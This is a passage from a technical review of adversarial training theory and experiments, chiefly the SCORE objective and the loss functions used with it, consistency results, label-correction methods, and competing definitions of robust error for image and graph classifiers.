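This failure does not come from a change in the true probability, which is one half at every point of the ball. The fixed target is therefore correct throughout, and SCORE is identical to the standard robust loss. The same sequence of models drives SCORE to zero while their robust error stays at 100%. If inconsistency were the cause of the problem in real networks, SCORE would not fix it.

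The trouble comes from indecision. Where the classes are evenly matched, a convex loss is lowest at a score of zero, and tiny wobbles around zero flip the label almost for free. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that, under mild assumptions, a loss is adversarially consistent if and only if it avoids this:

min over α of ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) < φ(0)

When the two classes are equally likely, the average loss must be lower for committing to either class than for a score of zero. The shifted sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(α−τ)) meets this condition for any positive τ. At τ = 1, its value is 0.73 for a score of zero but averages 0.5 for an extreme score in either direction. Squared error on the predicted probabilities fails the condition, since its minimum is also at a probability of one half.

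An earlier paper, *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021), concluded that no continuous loss is consistent in the adversarial setting without assumptions about the data. Meunier and colleagues object that this line of work counts a score of zero as an error for both classes, a convention under which convex losses fail even without an attacker. Frank and Niles-Weed instead assign a score of zero to one of the classes, which makes the shifted sigmoid, a continuous loss, consistent.

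Awasthi and colleagues also found that the worst-case convex losses in common use are not calibrated for restricted families of models, including networks with one hidden layer, and this finding is harder to dismiss. Roughly, a loss is calibrated if it passes the consistency test at each input separately. In the adversarial setting, calibration is necessary but not sufficient for consistency, as *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) also notes, because the best prediction at one point depends on every input that can be perturbed to reach it.

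Meunier and colleagues showed that the failure cannot occur if some classifier has a robust error of zero. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) gives a more general condition. If the data have a density over the whole input space, a convex loss such as cross-entropy is adversarially consistent for that distribution exactly when the classifier with the lowest robust error is unique, apart from regions whose labels don't affect that error. For two equally common classes that follow bell curves of equal width, uniqueness holds as long as ε is less than half the distance between the centres. At larger ε, the attacker can make the classes coincide. For bell curves with the same centre and different widths, uniqueness holds at every ε.

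*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) explains why minimising the surrogate can lead to different predictions from minimising the robust 0-1 error only where the attack leaves the classes exactly balanced. Any attack that is optimal against minimisers of the surrogate is also optimal against minimisers of the robust 0-1 error. Against such an attack, the surrogate's best response ranks the more common class first at each point, which also minimises the 0-1 error.

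The paper also bounds how quickly robust error approaches its minimum as the loss approaches its own. In one example, similar to the two squares, the probability of class +1 is ¼ on one interval and ¾ on another, and the attacker cannot move an input from one interval to the other. For cross-entropy, the distance of the robust error above its minimum is then at most about 20 times that of the loss, so a model whose loss is within 0.001 of the minimum has a robust error within about two percentage points of its minimum.

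It is unknown whether photographs meet these conditions. Frank gives a distribution for which the best robust classifier is not unique at any positive ε, even though the ordinary Bayes classifier is, and lists the general conditions for uniqueness as an open problem. The theorem also requires a density over all pixel values, which images lack if the manifold hypothesis is right. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, have since proved a uniqueness result for two classes with connected supports. They also showed that the best robust classifiers on a sample converge to the best one for the full distribution as the sample grows. But their loss is one minus the probability of the correct label, not cross-entropy. Apart from the averaging and counting arguments above, nearly all these guarantees are for two classes, while CIFAR-10 has ten.

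### What is left for the flaw to explain

If labels do not change within the perturbation sets, the fixed target can make a model's confidence wrong, but it cannot make the predicted labels wrong at the optimum. If labels do change, clean accuracy may suffer, but mainly because giving it up can lower the 0-1 robust error itself. Ties aside, a flaw in the loss can then reduce accuracy only because real training falls short of the optimum, owing to limited data and networks and imperfect optimisation.

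Even there the averaging may help. Suppose a network's output misses its target by 0.2 toward the wrong label. At b, it would output 0.4 and get the label wrong if its target were the true value of 0.6, but it would output 0.55 and get the label right if its target were the averaged value of 0.75. When R_Madry averages over inputs that share a label, the least certain prediction moves no closer to a tie, because an average is never below the smallest number in it. Confident predictions do move closer to a tie, but they usually keep enough margin to absorb such errors.

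In practice, the fixed target may still slow learning or encourage the overfitting that Dong and colleagues attributed to wrong labels on altered images. But if label invariance holds, the standard loss already has an optimum with the right labels, so any accuracy that a SCORE-inspired loss gains under AutoAttack must come from how networks learn.

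## Training with squared error in place of KL divergence

Pang and colleagues report no image classifier trained on SCORE itself. In their experiments on real images, they kept the two usual objectives, adversarial training and TRADES, and the original image's label as the target, but replaced KL divergence with squared error. They therefore tested a new way of measuring distance from the old target. Their results don't support the claim that this target is wrong unless squared error compensates for the error in it.

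### Why SCORE could not be minimised directly

The attack inside adversarial training follows the slope of the loss as x′ moves. Under the standard robust loss only the model's prediction changes with x′, and its slope is cheap to compute. Under SCORE the target moves as well. The gradient of the divergence at a point x is

∇ₓ KL( p_d ‖ p_θ ) = Σ_y p_d(y|x) [ −∇ₓ log p_θ(y|x) + ∇ₓ log p_d(y|x) · log( p_d(y|x) / p_θ(y|x) ) ]

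The network supplies everything that involves p_θ. The term ∇ₓ log p_d(y|x) is the direction in which to change the pixels so that the true probability of y rises fastest, and a set of labeled images contains no such directions. Bayes' rule turns the term into a difference:

∇ₓ log p_d(y|x) = ∇ₓ log p_d(x|y) − ∇ₓ log p_d(x)

The right side contains the slopes of two log densities, one for images with label y and one for all images. Score matching, a technique for training image generators, can estimate both, and these are the estimates that were too noisy to train a classifier. One likely reason is that most changes that make a picture more typical of cats also make it more typical of pictures in general, so the two slopes nearly cancel while the errors in their estimates remain. The formula also contains p_d(y|x), which nobody knows for an altered image. Pang and colleagues still consider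 score matching promising and principled, but they used a different approach.

### A bound that brings back the old target

The alternative to KL divergence relies on the triangle inequality, which KL divergence violates. Under a distance metric D, going from distribution A to distribution B through a third distribution M is never shorter than going directly: D(A, B) ≤ D(A, M) + D(M, B). A metric is also symmetric and is zero only between identical distributions. One example is the ℓ1 distance, the sum over classes of the absolute differences in probability.

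Let R_Madry^D and R_SCORE^D be the two losses with D in place of KL divergence, and let

C = E[ max over x′ in B(x) of D( p_d(·|x), p_d(·|x′) ) ]

C is the average distance that the truth itself can move within B(x), and it doesn't depend on the model. Theorem 1 states that

| R_Madry^D − C | ≤ R_SCORE^D ≤ R_Madry^D + C

For the proof, fix x and x′ and picture a triangle whose corners are the truth at x, the truth at x′ and the model's prediction at x′. The standard loss measures the side between the truth at x and the prediction. SCORE measures the side between the truth at x′ and the prediction, and C measures the side between the two truths. No side of a triangle is longer than the other two together, so

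D( p_d(·|x′), p_θ(·|x′) ) ≤ D( p_d(·|x′), p_d(·|x) ) + D( p_d(·|x), p_θ(·|x′) )

The inequality still holds when we take the maximum of each term over B(x), because the maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima. Averaging over x gives R_SCORE^D ≤ C + R_Madry^D. The same steps for the other two sides give R_Madry^D ≤ C + R_SCORE^D and C ≤ R_Madry^D + R_SCORE^D, which together form the left-hand bound.

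Since C is a constant, minimising the upper bound on SCORE is the same as minimising R_Madry^D, which requires no data gradients. But R_Madry^D is the standard robust loss with a different measure of distance. In the two-point example, where the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, the ℓ1 distance between the two true distributions is 0.3 + 0.3, so C = 0.6.

| Model | Training loss (R_Madry, ℓ1) | SCORE (ℓ1) | Upper bound on SCORE |
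|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (0.75 at both points) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Truthful (0.9 and 0.6) | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |

Both models satisfy the theorem, but the truthful model has twice the training loss of the flat one. Squared error ranks them in the same order, so training on either loss favors the flat model over the truthful one in this example. The bound is also very loose. It guarantees only that the flat model's SCORE is at most 0.9, and a model that outputs 0.45 at both points, which gets both labels wrong, has a SCORE of exactly 0.9.

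Pang and colleagues liken their method to variational learning, which also trains on a bound because the quantity of interest is intractable. In variational learning, training can shrink the gap between the bound and that quantity, but in their method the gap at the truthful model is always 2C. This gap is small only when the truth barely changes within B(x), in which case the standard loss already has nearly the right target.

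Another theorem in the paper makes the difference between the two losses easier to see. Let y* be the most probable class at x, and suppose the model gives y* too little probability and every other class too much. For small ε and the ℓ1 distance, SCORE is then approximately the clean loss plus

2ε · E ‖ ∇ₓ p_d(y*|x) − ∇ₓ p_θ(y*|x) ‖

For an ℓ∞ attacker, this norm is the sum of the absolute values over all pixels. The extra term is zero when the model's slope matches the true slope. The same calculation for the standard loss gives 2ε · E ‖ ∇ₓ p_θ(y*|x) ‖, which is zero only when the model's slope is zero. Pang and colleagues use their formula to explain why the gradients of robust networks tend to trace the outlines of objects. That explanation is hard to accept for networks trained on the standard loss, because that loss doesn't reward matching the true slope.

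### From distances to squared error

Squared error is not itself a metric, although its square root, the Euclidean distance, is one. Theorem 2 covers such cases. For any increasing convex function φ,

| R_SCORE^D − C | ≤ φ⁻¹( R_Madry^(φ∘D) )

where the loss on the right uses φ(D) in place of D. The triangle argument already gives |R_SCORE^D − C| ≤ R_Madry^D. Because φ is increasing, the worst x′ stays the same. Because φ is convex, applying it to an average gives at most the average of its values (Jensen's inequality), and the theorem follows. With φ(t) = t² and the Euclidean distance, SCORE is at most C plus the square root of the squared-error loss.

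KL divergence has a similar bound. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared ℓ1 distance between two distributions is at most twice their KL divergence. Pang and colleagues use this to prove that the ℓ1 version of SCORE differs from C by at most √(2 R_Madry), where R_Madry is the ordinary KL-based loss. The argument for squared error therefore justifies KL divergence about as well, and if squared error trains better networks, it must be for another reason.

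Theorem 3 extends the results to TRADES. For any metric D and any β of at least 1,

R_Madry^D ≤ R_TRADES^D ≤ (1 + 2β) · R_Madry^D

Both halves again follow from the triangle inequality, now applied to the model's predictions at x and x′ and the truth at x. Pang and colleagues conclude that the two losses are equivalent, so that what holds for one holds similarly for the other. That seems too strong, because at β = 6 the upper limit is 13 times the lower one, so the two losses could still rank models differently.

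Squared error also does not remove the flatness that TRADES produces in the two-point example. With squared error in both terms and β = 6, the best outputs are 0.756 at a and 0.744 at b, almost the same as with KL divergence.

### The early-stopping reading

In adversarial training, accuracy under attack eventually starts to fall on test images while it keeps rising on training images, a problem called robust overfitting. Theorem 1 suggests a reason. Once R_Madry^D drops below C, SCORE must be at least as large as the gap between them, so further training may push the model away from the truth. In a one-dimensional demonstration with the Euclidean distance, C was about 0.12, and SCORE began to rise when the training loss reached roughly that value. Pang and colleagues offer this as an insight, not a conclusive explanation. The theorem doesn't provide a stopping rule for photographs, because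 nobody can compute C for them.

A shortage of data looks like the more important cause of robust overfitting. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-10 alone, and its AutoAttack accuracy fell from 54.37% at its best checkpoint to 45.29% at the end. When they added a million generated images, it did not fall. The demonstration had ample data, and SCORE still rose. Robust overfitting also appears as a rising test loss against the fixed labels, whereas in the demonstration that loss kept falling. This difference would remain even if the extra images helped only by keeping the training loss above C. Dong and colleagues also found that the robust test error of a fairly large network goes down again after about 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, which Theorem 1 gives no reason to expect.

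### What squared error achieved

Theorem 1 applies to true distances, but training with them worked badly. Pang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small standard network, on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training and tried three learning rates for each loss. Clean accuracy reached at most 70.0% with the ℓ1 distance and 78.5% with the Euclidean distance, compared with 83.2% with KL divergence. They attribute this to how the losses grow. The logarithm in KL divergence concentrates training on images the model has not yet learned, which a plain distance does not do.

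They also tried three losses of the kind Theorem 2 covers. At the learning rate they chose for it, squared error reached 83.38% accuracy on clean images and 54.01% under a ten-step gradient attack, compared with 82.74% and 53.02% for KL divergence. At the same rate, the squared ℓ1 distance reached 81.49% and 52.00%, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, reached 81.27% and 51.85%. Theorem 2 supports all three losses equally, so it can't explain why only squared error beat KL divergence.

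The main experiments trained with squared error and measured robustness with AutoAttack. WideResNet-28-10 and WideResNet-70-16 are larger networks, with 36 million and 267 million parameters, and their training data included a million generated images.

| Dataset, network and method | KL divergence: clean / AutoAttack (%) | Squared error: clean / AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, adversarial training | 82.46 / 48.39 | 82.13 / 49.41 |
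| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, TRADES (β = 6) | 81.47 / 49.14 | 83.50 / 49.44 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, TRADES | 85.97 / 60.73 | 88.61 / 61.04 (β = 3) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, TRADES | 86.94 / 63.58 | 89.01 / 63.35 (β = 3) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10, TRADES | 59.18 / 30.81 | 63.66 / 31.08 (β = 3) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16, TRADES | 60.46 / 33.49 | 65.56 / 33.05 (β = 3) |

The cleanest comparison comes from the ResNet-18 results, which are averaged over five runs. In ordinary adversarial training, squared error raised robust accuracy by one point and left clean accuracy about the same. In TRADES, it raised clean accuracy by two points, while the change in robust accuracy was within the variation between runs. Clipping the loss at a threshold added at most another 0.7 points. The improvement doesn't seem to come from a weakened attack, since the accuracy of the WideResNet-28-10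 models fell to zero as the attacker's ε grew, as it should.

One possible reason for the improvement, independent of the target, is that squared error gives almost no weight to altered images that the model gets badly wrong, while cross-entropy gives them the most. With two classes, if p is the probability that the model gives to the image's label, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's log-odds has size 1 − p for cross-entropy and 4p(1 − p)² for squared error. Both are 0.5 at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.01 the gradient is 0.99 for cross-entropy and only 0.04 for squared error. If the network can't fit some of the images it gets badly wrong, giving them less weight could help it do better on the rest. This is a conjecture, but it fits the finding in *Robust Alignment* that weakening the attack on the most easily flipped training images can raise clean accuracy with almost no loss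 of robustness.

### How much of the gain comes with a lower β

The gains are larger for the wide networks, but those comparisons changed the number of epochs and the batch size as well as the loss. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, trained the KL baselines with TRADES for 800 epochs in batches of 1,024 images. Pang and colleagues used the same generated images but trained for 400 epochs in batches of 512, and compared their networks' accuracies with the published ones.

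The shorter schedule probably lowered the squared-error results. In a similar setup, Wang and colleagues doubled both the batch size and the number of epochs, which raised clean accuracy by 0.3 points and robust accuracy by 0.6 points. The squared-error runs also didn't use label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the given label to the other classes. KL training in this setup normally uses a smoothing of 0.1.

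The difference in β matters more. Pang and colleagues varied β with squared error on WideResNet-28-10, and Wang and colleagues later varied it with KL divergence on the same network, with the same number of epochs and batch size. Wang and colleagues' generated images came from a newer and better diffusion model, so only the changes within each column are comparable.

| β | Squared error, older pictures: clean / AutoAttack (%) | KL divergence, newer pictures: clean / AutoAttack (%) |
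|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86.64 / 60.78 | 90.77 / 63.23 |
| 5 | 87.19 / 61.05 | 91.12 / 63.35 |
| 4 | 87.89 / 61.11 | 91.30 / 63.11 |
| 3 | 88.60 / 60.89 | 91.83 / 63.03 |
| 2 | 89.28 / 60.13 | 92.46 / 62.32 |

Clean accuracy rose 2.6 points over the KL baseline, from 85.97% to 88.61%. With squared error at β = 6, it was 86.64%, only 0.7 points above the baseline, and the other 2.0 points came when β was lowered to 3. The baseline's β is missing from the comparison. If it was 5, as Wang and colleagues used in nearly the same setup, then 1.2 points came with the switch to squared error and 1.4 with the lower β.

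This split is only rough, because a given β has a different effect under each loss. If a prediction falls from 0.99 to 0.90 somewhere in B(x), the stability term in TRADES is 0.071 with KL divergence and 0.016 with squared error. If it falls from 0.60 to 0.51, the term is 0.016 with both. KL divergence penalises changes in confident predictions much more heavily than squared error does. The clean term changes as well, so setting β to 6 in both versions doesn't make them equally strict.

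A fairer comparison is between the effects of lowering β with each loss. With squared error, lowering β from 6 to 3 removed about 15% of the clean errors without reducing robust accuracy. With KL divergence, it removed about 11% and reduced robust accuracy by 0.2 points. Squared error may have a slightly better trade-off, but lowering β gave most of the same benefit with KL divergence.

The published KL baseline may also be too low. Wang and colleagues trained with KL divergence at β = 5 on generated pictures of varying quality, measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures that is lower for better generators. One set had an FID of 2.64, not far below the 3.28 they give for the older pictures. Both sets came from generators that received no class labels, so a separate classifier had to label the pictures. With the 2.64 set, the network reached 89.40% clean and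 61.92% robust accuracy, both higher than any squared-error result for that network. Better pictures probably explain part of the lead, but if Pang and colleagues had rerun KL divergence in their own setup, it would quite possibly have come much closer to squared error than the published baseline did.

Pang shared first authorship of the 2023 paper, which returned to KL divergence. A WideResNet-70-16 trained with TRADES at β = 5 and 50 million generated images reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Using more and better images had raised both accuracies by several points without changing the old target or divergence.

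### Correcting the labels of altered images

Dong and colleagues had already come closer to the idea behind SCORE in 2021, because they changed the target at x′. They first train a network by ordinary adversarial training. Then they train a second network, and the target for each altered image x′ is a mixture:

target at x′ = λ · (first network's prediction at x′, softened by a temperature T) + (1 − λ) · (original label)

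A temperature above 1 makes the prediction less confident. T and λ are chosen to minimise the cross-entropy on altered validation images. On CIFAR-10, this gave T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8, so four-fifths of the target depends on x′, as SCORE requires, with the first network's prediction used in place of the unknown true class probabilities.

On CIFAR-10, with a network about the size of ResNet-18, correcting the labels raised clean accuracy at the best checkpoint from 82.67% to 84.26% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.35% to 49.05%. By the end of training, robust accuracy had fallen to 41.42% with the original labels but only to 48.80% with the corrected ones. On CIFAR-100, both accuracies rose by about 1.5 points at the best checkpoint. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, robust accuracy rose by 1.1 points and clean accuracy fell by 0.3.

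These results support the idea that the target is wrong more strongly than the squared-error results do. In ordinary adversarial training on a similar network, squared error raised only robust accuracy, and by a smaller amount.

This support is not conclusive, because training one network on another's predictions (distillation) often helps for reasons unrelated to adversarial attacks. Soft labels, for instance, carry information about which classes resemble each other. Isolating the effect of a moving target would require a control in which the second network learns from the first network's prediction at the original x, and the comparisons on these three datasets don't include one. In the same comparisons, distillation with fixed settings of T = 2 and λ = 0.5 reached 82.89% clean accuracy and 48.76% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so most of the robustness gain didn't depend on careful tuning,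 though most of the gain in clean accuracy did.

The first network's predictions may also be a poor stand-in for the true label distribution. Dong and colleagues prove that an adversarially trained network approximates that distribution with high probability, but their error bound grows with the attack radius and with how steeply the network's predictions change. The first network learned from the fixed labels, so it should share the flatness that the second is meant to avoid. The altered validation images presumably kept the labels of the originals. If so, T and λ were fitted to labels that the method treats as noisy.

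### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have mostly kept the fixed label. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, use KL divergence to build the attack. One version chooses the x′ that maximises the cross-entropy plus the KL divergence between the predictions at x and x′. Another approximates this divergence, for a small change δ, as ½ δᵀF(x)δ, where F(x) is the Fisher information matrix, a table of how sensitive the predicted distribution is to each pair of pixels. The attack then takes one step based on the leading eigenvector of F(x), the direction in which the prediction changes most. Both versions train the network to give x′ the original label. The method improved robustness in their experiments, but they ran AutoAttack with a Euclidean limit of 0.5 instead of the usual 8/255 per pixel, so their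 accuracies aren't comparable with the ones above.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also trains the classifier to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model during adversarial training, which consistently improved results across several datasets. Image generators evidently contain information that helps a robust classifier, even though their estimates of ∇ₓ log p_d were too noisy for SCORE.

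*Robust Alignment*, by Wang and colleagues, has the most in common with SCORE. They argue that the predicted label should stay the same within B(x) while the model's internal picture of the image changes along with the pixels. Formally, if Δ = x′ − x and h is the output of any layer, then

h(x + μΔ) − h(x) = μ · ( h(x′) − h(x) ) for every μ between 0 and 1

so that half of the perturbation produces half of the internal change. They don't train on this condition directly. Besides weakening the attack on easily flipped images, they add a consistency term to the loss. The term starts from two randomly cropped or otherwise varied copies of an image, attacks both and blends the results. It then compares the prediction for the blend with a blend of the predictions for the two unattacked copies. As with squared error, the training loss doesn't fully carry out the idea that inspired it: the target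 still comes from unattacked images, so the term still rewards an output that stays put.

With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method reached 83.69% clean and 47.94% robust accuracy, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for ordinary adversarial training. An earlier consistency method came within 0.3 points of it on both measures, about the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues then added their method to ReBAT, a stronger training recipe. They used a close relative of ResNet-18 to compare the result with published methods, including ReBAT itself and weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's parameters during training.

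| Method, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with weight averaging | 83.50 | 49.89 |
| Distillation with weight averaging (2021) | 84.06 | 49.82 |
| ReBAT (2023) | 82.09 | 50.72 |
| RPAT (2025) | 82.27 | 50.75 |
| Robust Alignment (2026) | 82.76 | 51.65 |

Robust Alignment improves on RPAT in both columns, by 0.5 and 0.9 points. Compared with plain weight averaging, its robust accuracy is 1.8 points higher, but its clean accuracy is 0.7 points lower. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy is 2.3 points higher than weight averaging's and its clean accuracy 0.3 points lower. For small networks without extra data, recent changes to the training objective have moved the trade-off by a point or two, far less than the gap of roughly 10 points in clean accuracy between these networks and ordinary ones.

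## Definitions that let a perturbation change the correct label

Every accuracy under attack quoted so far comes from comparing the model's prediction at x′ with the label of x. That test is appropriate for SCORE only under the label-invariance condition, which Pang and colleagues assume.

### SCORE as a count of errors

Let ŷ(x) be the model's predicted label and y*(x) the hard label of the true distribution at x. Pang and colleagues write the two robust errors as

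usual robust error = E[ max over x′ in B(x) of 1{ŷ(x′) ≠ y*(x)} ]

0-1 SCORE = E[ max over x′ in B(x) of 1{ŷ(x′) ≠ y*(x′)} ]

Both formulas measure error against the hard label, whereas leaderboards measure it against the label that came with each picture. The Bayes classifier therefore has zero clean error under these formulas, even on blurry pictures.

Under label invariance, y*(x′) equals y*(x) for every x′ in B(x), so the formulas agree term by term. Pang and colleagues note that researchers widely accept this assumption.

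When a perturbation changes the correct label, the usual definition of robust error counts correct answers as errors and wrong answers as correct. If an alteration really does turn a cat into a dog, a model that still answers "cat" is counted as robust. This bias grows with the perturbation set. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that once the set covers the whole input space, a constant answer has the lowest robust error under the usual definition.

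### The same definition in 2018

0-1 SCORE was not a new definition. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions then in use by what each compares with the model's prediction at x′.

| Name | The model's answer at x′ should match |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | its own answer at x |
| Corrupted instance | the correct label of x |
| Error region | the correct label of x′ |

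The corrupted-instance version is the usual robust error, and the error-region version has the same form as 0-1 SCORE. Gourdeau and colleagues call the first "constant in the ball" and the second "exact in the ball", and these match the sensitivity and fidelity views of robustness. Both groups prefer the error-region version, which assigns no error to a perfectly correct classifier. SCORE added a training loss in which the whole label distribution, not just the top label, changes with x′.

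The error-region definition can also be stricter than the usual one. Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on logical rules that output 1 when certain bits of a random string are all 1. In one case their formulas cover, the correct rule checks ten bits, and a learned rule checks the same ten and 30 more. Both rules output 0 for almost every string, so the learned rule's clean error is only about 0.1%. The learned rule is very robust by the usual measure, because an attacker has to flip about 20 bits on average to make it output 1. But flipping about five bits is enough to make 1 the correct output, and the learned rule will nearly always still output 0, which the error-region definition counts as an error. Find-S, a classic learning algorithm, often produces overly specific rules like this one.

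The redefinition also doesn't make robustness easy to achieve. Only an exactly correct classifier is guaranteed an error-region risk of zero. For uniformly random strings of n bits, Diochnos and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean error of 1% has a robust error of at least 50% if an attacker can flip about 1.17√n bits, which is 117 bits out of 10,000. These numbers don't apply to photographs, which are not uniformly random, but the result shows that half of all inputs can be close to a misclassified one even when the classifier makes very few errors. Robustness in this sense may therefore require more accuracy than anyone can achieve.

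### Robustness relative to a reference classifier

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* takes a different route and drops the points where the label changes. Let g be a reference classifier, which stands for whatever decides the correct label. Moving x to x′ counts as an attack on the model f only if

f(x) = g(x), g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ g(x)

The adversarial risk of f is the share of inputs x for which B(x) contains such an x′. Inputs that f already misclassifies don't count, because the clean error includes them. Suggala and colleagues minimise the clean error plus λ times the adversarial risk.

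By Theorem 1 in their paper, robustness and accuracy do not conflict when the reference g is itself a Bayes classifier. The proof for the 0-1 case is short. If f equals g, the adversarial risk is zero and the clean error is as low as possible. Both terms reach their minimum together, so any other minimiser must also have the lowest clean error. The theorem needs no label-invariance condition because the definition already excludes every x′ that would violate it.

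The theorem does not specify which Bayes classifier to use, and Bayes classifiers can differ where there are no natural data. Suggala and colleagues prove that this choice can matter, using an example where the data occupy a low-dimensional slice of the input space. Gradient descent from a random start finds a linear classifier that is as accurate as any, but its adversarial risk, measured against the intended reference, is at least 95%. This holds even for perturbations that shrink as the number of unused dimensions grows. The definition is therefore incomplete unless it specifies g's labels away from the data.

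Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, let the nearest natural input decide. With two classes, let μ⁺ be the natural inputs whose more probable label is +1 and μ⁻ those whose more probable label is −1. Their "neighborhood preserving" Bayes classifier answers +1 wherever μ⁺ is at least as near as μ⁻. On natural inputs it agrees with the ordinary Bayes classifier. They also replace the fixed B(x) with a region V(x) that depends on the data:

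V(x) = { x′ : x′ is nearer to x than to any natural input with the other label }

They count exact ties in probability as the other label. The new classifier labels all of V(x) correctly as often as the Bayes classifier labels x correctly, so its robustness does not reduce accuracy. They also prove that no classifier can keep that accuracy while being robust on strictly larger regions around every input. Ordinary nearest-neighbour voting converges to this classifier if the number of voters grows faster than the logarithm of the sample size. With fewer voters it can fail, even when the input is a single number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

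Chowdhury and Urner use the same extension in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*. Write Ball_h(x) for the largest ball around x on which a classifier h gives a constant answer, and let h* be the extended Bayes classifier. Their adaptive robust loss is

1{ h(x) ≠ y, or Ball_h(x) does not contain Ball_h*(x) }

They substitute a ball around x that they can compute from the training set, with a radius of up to half the distance from x to the nearest example with a different label. Balls with different labels then never overlap. They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on randomly sampled points from these balls still learns the right labels if the labels are certain, but the number of examples the guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so it guarantees nothing in practice for photographs.

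The nearest-input rule supplies the correct labels that SCORE needs for altered images that never occur naturally. An image 8/255 away from a photograph of a cat gets the label "cat" unless a natural image of another class is nearer. Most people would agree with that label. The weakness of both proposals is that the data determine the size of the perturbation set. If images of a cat and a truck were very close together, the region around each in which a classifier must be robust would shrink, even though an attacker's abilities would not change.

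For a fixed ε, Chowdhury and Urner also prove that the classifier with the lowest robust error has a clean error at most m above the Bayes classifier's, where m is the share of inputs x whose perturbation set B(x) contains a point with a different Bayes label. The Bayes classifier can fail the usual robust test only by mislabeling x or by changing its label within B(x), so its robust error is at most its clean error plus m. The lowest robust error is no higher than this, and a classifier's clean error can't exceed its robust error.

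Under the usual 0-1 definition, the accuracy that a perfect minimiser of robust error must give up is at most the share of inputs with a label change within the perturbation radius ε. Robust CIFAR-10 networks are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than comparable ordinary ones. To force a loss that large on a perfect minimiser, label changes would have to occur within ε of at least 7.6% of images. But the limit rises quickly if ε is too large. Chowdhury and Urner give a distribution with well-separated classes on which a radius just past the safe range can make the most accurate classifier and the most robust one disagree on half of all inputs.

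### Robustness past the point where the label changes

A model that always gives the same answer has no adversarial risk under the definition of Suggala and colleagues. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, added a measure that catches it. They call x′ an over-robust example if

f(x) = g(x), g(x′) ≠ g(x) and f(x′) = f(x)

A perturbation can change the correct label while the model's prediction stays the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues described this failure in image classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), where people judged whether the class had changed. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) likewise separates perturbed images that keep the correct label from those that change it. Gosch and colleagues prove that if g is a Bayes classifier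 and both adversarial and over-robust examples are penalised, every classifier that minimises the total penalty is also a Bayes classifier.

Gosch and colleagues then measured over-robustness in graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, from each node's features and links. They generated artificial networks of 1,000 nodes in two classes, with about four links per node, mostly to nodes of the same class. The attacker adds or removes links. Because the researchers knew the generating process, they could compute the Bayes classifier and tell exactly when the correct label changed. The table gives the results for classes whose average features lie one standard deviation apart.

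| Links added to nodes of the other class | Nodes whose most probable class changed (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 25.7 |
| 3 | 46.8 |
| 4 | 66.6 |
| Two more than the node already has | 99.4 |

Attacks of this size are standard. A model whose predictions stayed the same after an attack added three links would be wrong on nearly half of the altered nodes.

Gosch and colleagues measured how much reported robustness was of this kind by comparing the number of link changes a model withstood in total with the number it withstood before the correct label changed. With less informative features (half a standard deviation apart), 30.3% of a standard graph network's robustness came after the correct label had changed. Feeding the known labels of other nodes into the prediction reduced this to 20.9% without lowering test accuracy. These figures come from a deliberately weak attack. Under Nettack,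 a stronger attack, the standard network's share was 11.4%.

When the attack was strong, the usual measure and the corrected one ranked the models in the same order, which is reassuring for leaderboards. Under weak attacks, the order could change considerably. The results provide little evidence about photographs, because one link out of four is a quarter of what the graph shows about a node's neighbours, whereas 8/255 is a faint change to a pixel. Even for real graphs, the evidence is indirect, because nobody can confirm over-robustness without a Bayes classifier. In a citation network, the typical paper with a single link kept its predicted class through more than ten changes, which looks like over-robustness.

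### One example under each definition

In this example, the two equally likely images a and b are again in each other's perturbation sets, and the true probability of class 1 is 0.9 at a and 0.2 at b. The hard label is 1 at a and 0 at b, so label invariance fails. The table compares the Bayes classifier with a model that always answers 1, both scored against hard labels.

| Measure | Bayes classifier | Always 1 |
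|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0 | 0.5 |
| Prediction change | 1 | 0 |
| Usual robust error | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0-1 SCORE (error region) | 0 | 1 |
| Adversarial risk, Bayes reference | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive robust loss | 0 | 0.5 |
| Over-robustness | 0 | 0.5 |

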